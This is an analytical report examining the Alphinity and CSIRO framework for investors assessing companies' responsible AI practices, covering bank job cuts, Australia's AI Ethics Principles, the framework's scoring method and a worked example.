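Companies repeatedly told the interviewers that AI would take over dull tasks and make people more productive, but would not replace them. Alphinity and CSIRO attribute this view to the companies, and include job losses in their own description of labour issues.

Commonwealth Bank soon tested the claim when it announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because of an AI voice bot. The Finance Sector Union objected that calls were increasing, and that managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank reversed the decision. Information Age's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error* quotes the bank's explanation that the original assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". The bank apologised and let the workers stay, move to another role or take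 redundancy.

The bank had tried to replace the people with the bot, which companies had said would not happen. The episode still supports what companies had said in one sense, because the bot did not work well enough without the people. The problem was not a lack of technical skill, since the bank ranked fourth in the world for AI maturity, as Martin (2026) reports in *CommBank tops Asia-Pacific AI ranking, fast-tracks engineer training*.

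Larger cuts followed. Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026) reports that, by the union's count, Commonwealth Bank cut more than 1,000 jobs in 2026. The bank replied that more than 500 affected staff had moved to other roles, and it has a A$90 million programme to train staff for work with AI. The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026) reports that ANZ shed 3,500 staff in the year to September 2026 and that Westpac planned to cut 250. These are the three banks in the case studies.

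It isn't clear how many of these jobs were lost because of AI. The union estimates that Australian banks cut more than 10,000 jobs in two years and attributes many of the losses to AI or offshoring, but it doesn't separate the two. Microsoft made a more direct link to AI when it offered buyouts to a quarter of its roughly 223,000 employees as it reshaped its workforce for the technology, according to 凤凰网's *澳新银行CEO马托斯警告* (2026), a Chinese news report. Buyouts are voluntary, but an offer on that scale is hard to reconcile with a promise that AI will only help people do their jobs.

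The same report covers a parliamentary hearing in November 2026 at which ANZ's chief executive, Nuno Matos, said that AI job losses of up to 50% would be a global crisis. He was describing a possibility rather than making a forecast, but companies had sounded much more confident in 2023.

None of the ten indicators covers jobs. The closest is staff awareness, but a bank could earn that point by teaching employees about AI and still lay them off soon afterwards. An investor concerned about jobs has to raise the issue separately or go on to the deep dive.

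### What a point is evidence of

Companies earn most of the points for having a process in place. A company gets a point for having an awareness programme, whether or not staff learn from it, and another for tracking incidents, however many it has had. Alphinity and CSIRO repeatedly found companies that had responsible AI frameworks but showed little evidence of using them. The system integration indicator is meant to detect this, but it is worth one point out of ten and depends heavily on what the company tells the investor.

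The team cannot use the interviews to test whether high scores are associated with fewer harms, because the interviews helped it design the indicators. It would need to score other companies and track what happened to them.

Alphinity and CSIRO describe this step as a high-level check, with the detailed questions left to the deep dive. That is reasonable for an investor with dozens of companies to cover and perhaps half an hour for each. But the report gives two different rules for choosing which companies go on to the deep dive. One recommends it for companies that have high-risk uses of AI and score poorly on governance. The other recommends it for companies that invest heavily in AI and have material uses for it, regardless of their governance score. The second rule is safer, because under the first a retailer with a policy, a committee and a training programme could avoid the deep dive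 even if its stores scanned customers' faces without proper notice.

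## How does it turn Australia's AI Ethics Principles into an assessment?

The deep dive, the framework's third step, examines a company against the eight principles that the Australian government published in 2019. The principles are voluntary. In short, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia’s AI Ethics Principles* (2019) sets these expectations:

- Human, social and environmental wellbeing: AI should benefit individuals, society and the environment.
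- Human-centred values: AI should respect human rights, diversity and people's freedom to make their own choices.
- Fairness: AI should be inclusive and accessible, and should not discriminate unfairly.
- Privacy protection and security: AI should respect people's privacy and keep their data secure.
- Reliability and safety: AI should work reliably for its intended purpose.
- Transparency and explainability: People should be able to find out when they are dealing with AI and when it significantly affects them.
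- Contestability: People should have a timely way to challenge an AI system that significantly affects them, their community or the environment.
- Accountability: The people responsible for each stage of an AI system should be identifiable and answerable for its results, and humans should be able to oversee it.

### Where the principles stand in 2026

The government has partly moved on from this list. On its page, updated in December 2025, the department describes the principles in the past tense, saying they "guided" businesses and governments. It refers readers to newer advice that "evolves" them, the National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025). This guidance has six practices for organisations: decide who is accountable, understand impacts, measure and manage risks, share essential information, test and monitor systems, and maintain human control.

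The six practices keep much of the eight principles in a more practical form. For instance, the contestability principle is now an instruction to set up ways for people to challenge AI decisions, with stronger ones where the impact is more serious. Lee Hickin, who runs the National AI Centre, says the practices remain aligned with the principles. But the introductory version of the guidance has no step on energy use, emissions or any other environmental effect, and it doesn't mention human rights by name. An ESG analyst who used the six practices instead of the eight principles would lose two subjects that ESG analysts normally cover.

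Australian governments still use the principles for their own AI. Their national scheme for checking these systems is based on the principles, according to the Department of Finance's *Statement from Data and Digital Ministers*, which was still online in September 2026. Companies face more change, as Gupta (2026) reports in *New Australian Standards for AI promise creative protections and datacentre rules* that the federal government announced an Office of AI and a set of Australian Standards for AI in July 2026. Sibenco, a consultancy, expects the standards to build on existing arrangements and regards the six practices as the main benchmark for now.

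The principles therefore remain a reasonable basis for questions, but a company that has organised its AI governance since late 2025 may well have used the newer list. An investor should be ready to accept evidence based on that list.

### How the principles connect to ESG topics

Alphinity and CSIRO use a diagram to link the principles to the framework's 12 ESG topics. The alignment is uneven, as the table of links in the team's August 2024 paper shows, although the National AI Centre sees strong alignment in the diagram. The privacy principle closely matches the data privacy and cybersecurity topic, and the accountability principle closely matches the governance topics, but greenhouse gas emissions connect to only four of the deep dive's 42 detailed questions.

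The framework has only four questions on emissions because it is based on Australia's AI Ethics Principles. One of the eight principles covers the environment together with people and society, and the official text of two others mentions it only briefly. Four questions may be enough for a retailer with a chatbot, but they are few for a cloud company whose data centres use as much power as a city. The links show where two subjects overlap, but an analyst still has to decide how much each matters for the company.

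The links are most useful as a starting point. An analyst who has spent years on modern slavery may not know how to approach "human-centred values", but can select human rights as a topic and look for the question about whether the company includes AI in its modern slavery disclosures.

### The questions and metrics

Each principle has one lead question. Below the lead questions, there are 27 indicators, such as bias or cyber security, and 42 sub-questions about particular practices. The team also suggests 43 guide metrics, quantities that a company could measure and publish. The report includes 18 of the sub-questions, and the table paraphrases one for each principle.

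| Principle | Sample sub-question | Guide metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | Does the company assess the AI system's effects on society beyond its users? | Change in number of employees; cost savings from AI |
| Human-centred values | Does it include AI in its human rights and modern slavery strategy and disclosures? | Numbers of AI-related human rights risks and of audits for them |
| Fairness | Does it guard against bias in the data its AI uses? | Diversity of the data by gender, demographic group and place |
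| Privacy and security | Does it have proper measures against attacks? | Number of cyber security incidents related to AI |
| Reliability and safety | Do independent experts evaluate its models? | Rate of independent evaluation |
| Transparency | Does it tell users when they are interacting with AI? | Percentage of interactions in which it does so |
| Contestability | Can people outside the company complain through several channels? | Number of complaints; completion rate; time to resolve them |
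| Accountability | Does it clearly define AI roles and responsibilities? | Percentage of AI roles and responsibilities defined |

Contestability, for example, is a principle that the four earlier frameworks all left out, according to the team's own comparison. Under this principle, if a bank's credit model rejects someone for a loan, that person should have a timely process for challenging the decision. The lead question for an investor to ask is what mechanisms the bank has for people to challenge the use or results of its AI. One of the indicators is external complaints management, and its sub-question is whether the bank has a complaints process with several channels, such as a hotline and an online form. The metrics are the number of complaints, the completion rate and the time taken to resolve them.

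Each step makes the principle easier to check but omits part of it. Under the government's fuller explanation, people need enough access to the information the algorithm used, and to its inferences from that information, to make an effective challenge. The printed sub-questions and metrics cover only the complaints process. A bank could do well on completion and speed by rejecting every complaint within a day. An investor would learn more by also asking how often the bank changes its decision after a complaint and what reasons it gives the applicant.

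Several other metrics are also hard to interpret. A low number of complaints may mean that the AI works well or that customers can't find the complaint form. More audits for human rights risks are probably a good sign, but a higher number of risks could mean worse practices or a more thorough search. Cost savings are an odd measure of social impact, since they may come from the job losses that an investor is worried about. The change in employee numbers is more useful, and it partly makes up for the governance step, where none of the ten indicators covers jobs. Two of the 18 printed sub-questions, one on protecting people affected by AI and one on inclusion, have no metric.

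Investors can shorten the list of questions by filtering for ESG topic, type of AI system, and whether the company develops AI, buys it or does both. The last filter matters because a developer can describe the data it trained a model on, whereas a retailer that rents a chatbot may know only what its supplier has told it. The type of system also matters. The question about independent evaluation, for example, is aimed particularly at foundation models, large models that developers adapt to many tasks.

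### Where the questions come from

The team took most of its raw material from Data61's question bank and metrics catalogue. *Responsible AI Question Bank* (Lee, Perera and colleagues, 2024) presents a later version of the question bank. This version organises risk questions around ethics principles such as fairness and accountability, and is meant to help with new rules such as the EU AI Act. Because the question bank is for AI projects in general, the team had to reduce it to something an investor could use and add the links to ESG.

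About two thirds of the 42 questions draw on the EU AI Act or on the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US standards agency NIST published in January 2023. The team also consulted ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI inside an organisation. So although the assessment's eight headings are Australian, much of its content is international. This helps investors with global portfolios, because a Spanish bank or an American software company may already keep the relevant records for the European or US framework. It also means most of the questions should stay useful even if Australia replaces the principles.

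### How the scoring works

The investor gives each sub-question a score from 0 to 5, and the toolkit averages the scores under each principle. If a principle has n sub-questions with scores s₁ to sₙ, its result is:

P = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

The August 2024 paper sets these grades:

- Strong: P is 4.5 or more.
- Moderate: P is at least 3 but below 4.5.
- Weak: P is at least 1.5 but below 3.
- Unacceptable: P is below 1.5.

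The investor makes the final judgement and can depart from the calculated grade.

Suppose an investor assesses a lender on fairness using the three sub-questions printed in the report. The lender gets 5 for the diversity of its AI team, 4 for including accessibility in its design and testing, and 0 for guarding against bias in its data. The average is (5 + 4 + 0) / 3 = 3, which is moderate, even though the lender scored 0 on the issue most likely to harm its borrowers. If the investor had asked only about bias, the lender would have been rated unacceptable.

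The choice of questions can move a company by two grades, and analysts using the filters are likely to choose different ones. Two analysts who want to compare companies need to agree on the questions beforehand, and should look at the lowest score under each principle as well as the average. The top grade allows far fewer lost points, since with three questions a company needs at least 14 of the 15 points to rate strong.

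A bigger problem is that the scale measures how fully a company discloses its practices rather than how good they are. One lender could publish detailed tests showing that its model turns down women more often than men in the same financial position, and admit that it hasn't fixed the problem. Another could find the same fault, correct it and say nothing in public. The first could score higher on bias, although a woman applying for a loan would be better off with the second.

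Meetings reduce this problem, because the second lender can explain its work to the investor in private. But the lender has to agree to talk, and about a third of the companies invited to the project's own interviews declined. The other safeguard is the investor's final judgement. An investor would be sensible to keep separate notes for each question on how much the company revealed and whether its practice was good.

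### The case for disclosure

Alphinity and CSIRO put so much weight on disclosure because companies seldom publish figures on responsible AI, which makes it hard for investors to judge performance or even to know what best practice looks like. In the interviews, some companies were enthusiastic about AI and investing heavily in it, but did not mention it in their risk statements or annual reports. An investor who relied on those documents would have missed both the opportunity and the risk.

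Alphinity and CSIRO also argue that disclosure benefits companies. It helps them keep the public's acceptance and prepare for possible future reporting rules, and a published policy commits them to something others can check. The partners expected investors to have to get many answers in meetings at first. They hoped companies would publish more as awareness grew and more investors used the framework to question them.

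This would particularly help investors who can't get a meeting with management. Alphinity has such meetings often, but someone with a few hundred shares in a bank has only the bank's public documents. CSIRO also wants the disclosures to be standardised, and it is right to, because an investor can compare one bank's 12 AI incidents with another's three only if both banks count incidents the same way. The guide metrics are a first step towards a standard, but some would need much tighter definitions. A "data governance compliance rate", for example, could be almost any number, depending on which rules a company counts.

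### The consumer company, step by step

The report's worked example features an imaginary consumer company that already uses AI for supply chain management, floor design, stock management and an internal chatbot, and is exploring it for marketing and customer service. In the flowchart, the investor identifies four use cases, but the text lists five. Supply chain traceability and the customer offering are material, while floor design, stock management and the chatbot are not.

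Both material uses are rated medium for materiality, although supply chain traceability has high environmental and social impact and the customer offering has only medium. The high impact rating is surprising because the August 2024 paper gives all three consumer uses, including supply chain management, medium impact. The example also rates both uses "high" for future uptake, which the materiality formula leaves out. Future uptake is worth considering, but an investor who follows the example has no instructions for rating it or including it in the formula.

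After calling investor relations, the investor gives the company governance points for board accountability, board capability, its policy on sensitive uses, dedicated responsibility and system integration. The company has no public AI policy, targets, staff awareness programme, incident tracking or published metrics, so it scores 5 out of 10, which is moderate.

For the deep dive, a call with the company's responsible AI officer, or a similar expert, provides the evidence for four principles.

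| Principle | Grade | What the company has | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | Weak | Nothing listed | Environmental and social impact assessments |
| Human-centred values | Moderate | A policy of keeping a human involved | AI risks in its modern slavery statement; figures on the diversity of its AI team |
| Privacy and security | Weak | Appropriate policies and processes | Evidence of regular audits and reporting; enough information on compliance with privacy laws |
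| Accountability | Acceptable | Clear roles; a risk system that deals with serious incidents | Any mention of records for tracing what AI systems did |

"Moderate" and "acceptable" are probably the same grade. The report's summary of the method lists the grades as unacceptable, weak, acceptable and strong, while the paper uses "moderate" instead of "acceptable". Someone who reads only the example could easily think the company did better on accountability than on human-centred values. The example doesn't include the scores for the sub-questions, so readers can't check.

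The privacy grade depends heavily on disclosure. The company has appropriate policies and processes but still rates weak because it has given too little evidence of audits and legal compliance. That may be fair, since a policy that nobody audits may not work. But the investor can't tell whether the company skips audits or just doesn't disclose them, and each would call for a different response.

The accountability result also seems to conflict with the previous step. The company got no point for tracking AI incidents and reporting them internally, yet its risk management system deals with serious ones. Perhaps the company handles serious incidents without logging smaller ones. Or perhaps the AI expert knew about a system that investor relations didn't, in which case the investor should correct the governance score.

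Alphinity and CSIRO give no reason for choosing these four principles, and leaving out transparency is strange. Under the medium regulatory category, companies should tell people enough to decide whether to keep using the AI. The company is about to put AI in front of its customers, so one of the most obvious questions is whether it will tell them about it. Contestability matters here too, for instance if a chatbot wrongly refuses a refund.

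The investor ends with four requests:

- Publish a responsible AI policy or framework.
- Complete a social impact assessment, and confirm the benefits and limits of using AI in the supply chain, marketing and customer service.
- Start a programme to improve employees' understanding of AI.
- Disclose more about privacy and security audits and compliance with privacy laws.

The first and third are based directly on gaps found in the governance step, so the investor could have made them after the short call to investor relations. The other two came from the deep dive and are more specific to the company. The deep dive also found gaps that the investor didn't pursue. The company had done neither an environmental nor a social assessment, but the investor asked only for the social one, even though the supply chain tool was the use rated high for environmental and social impact.
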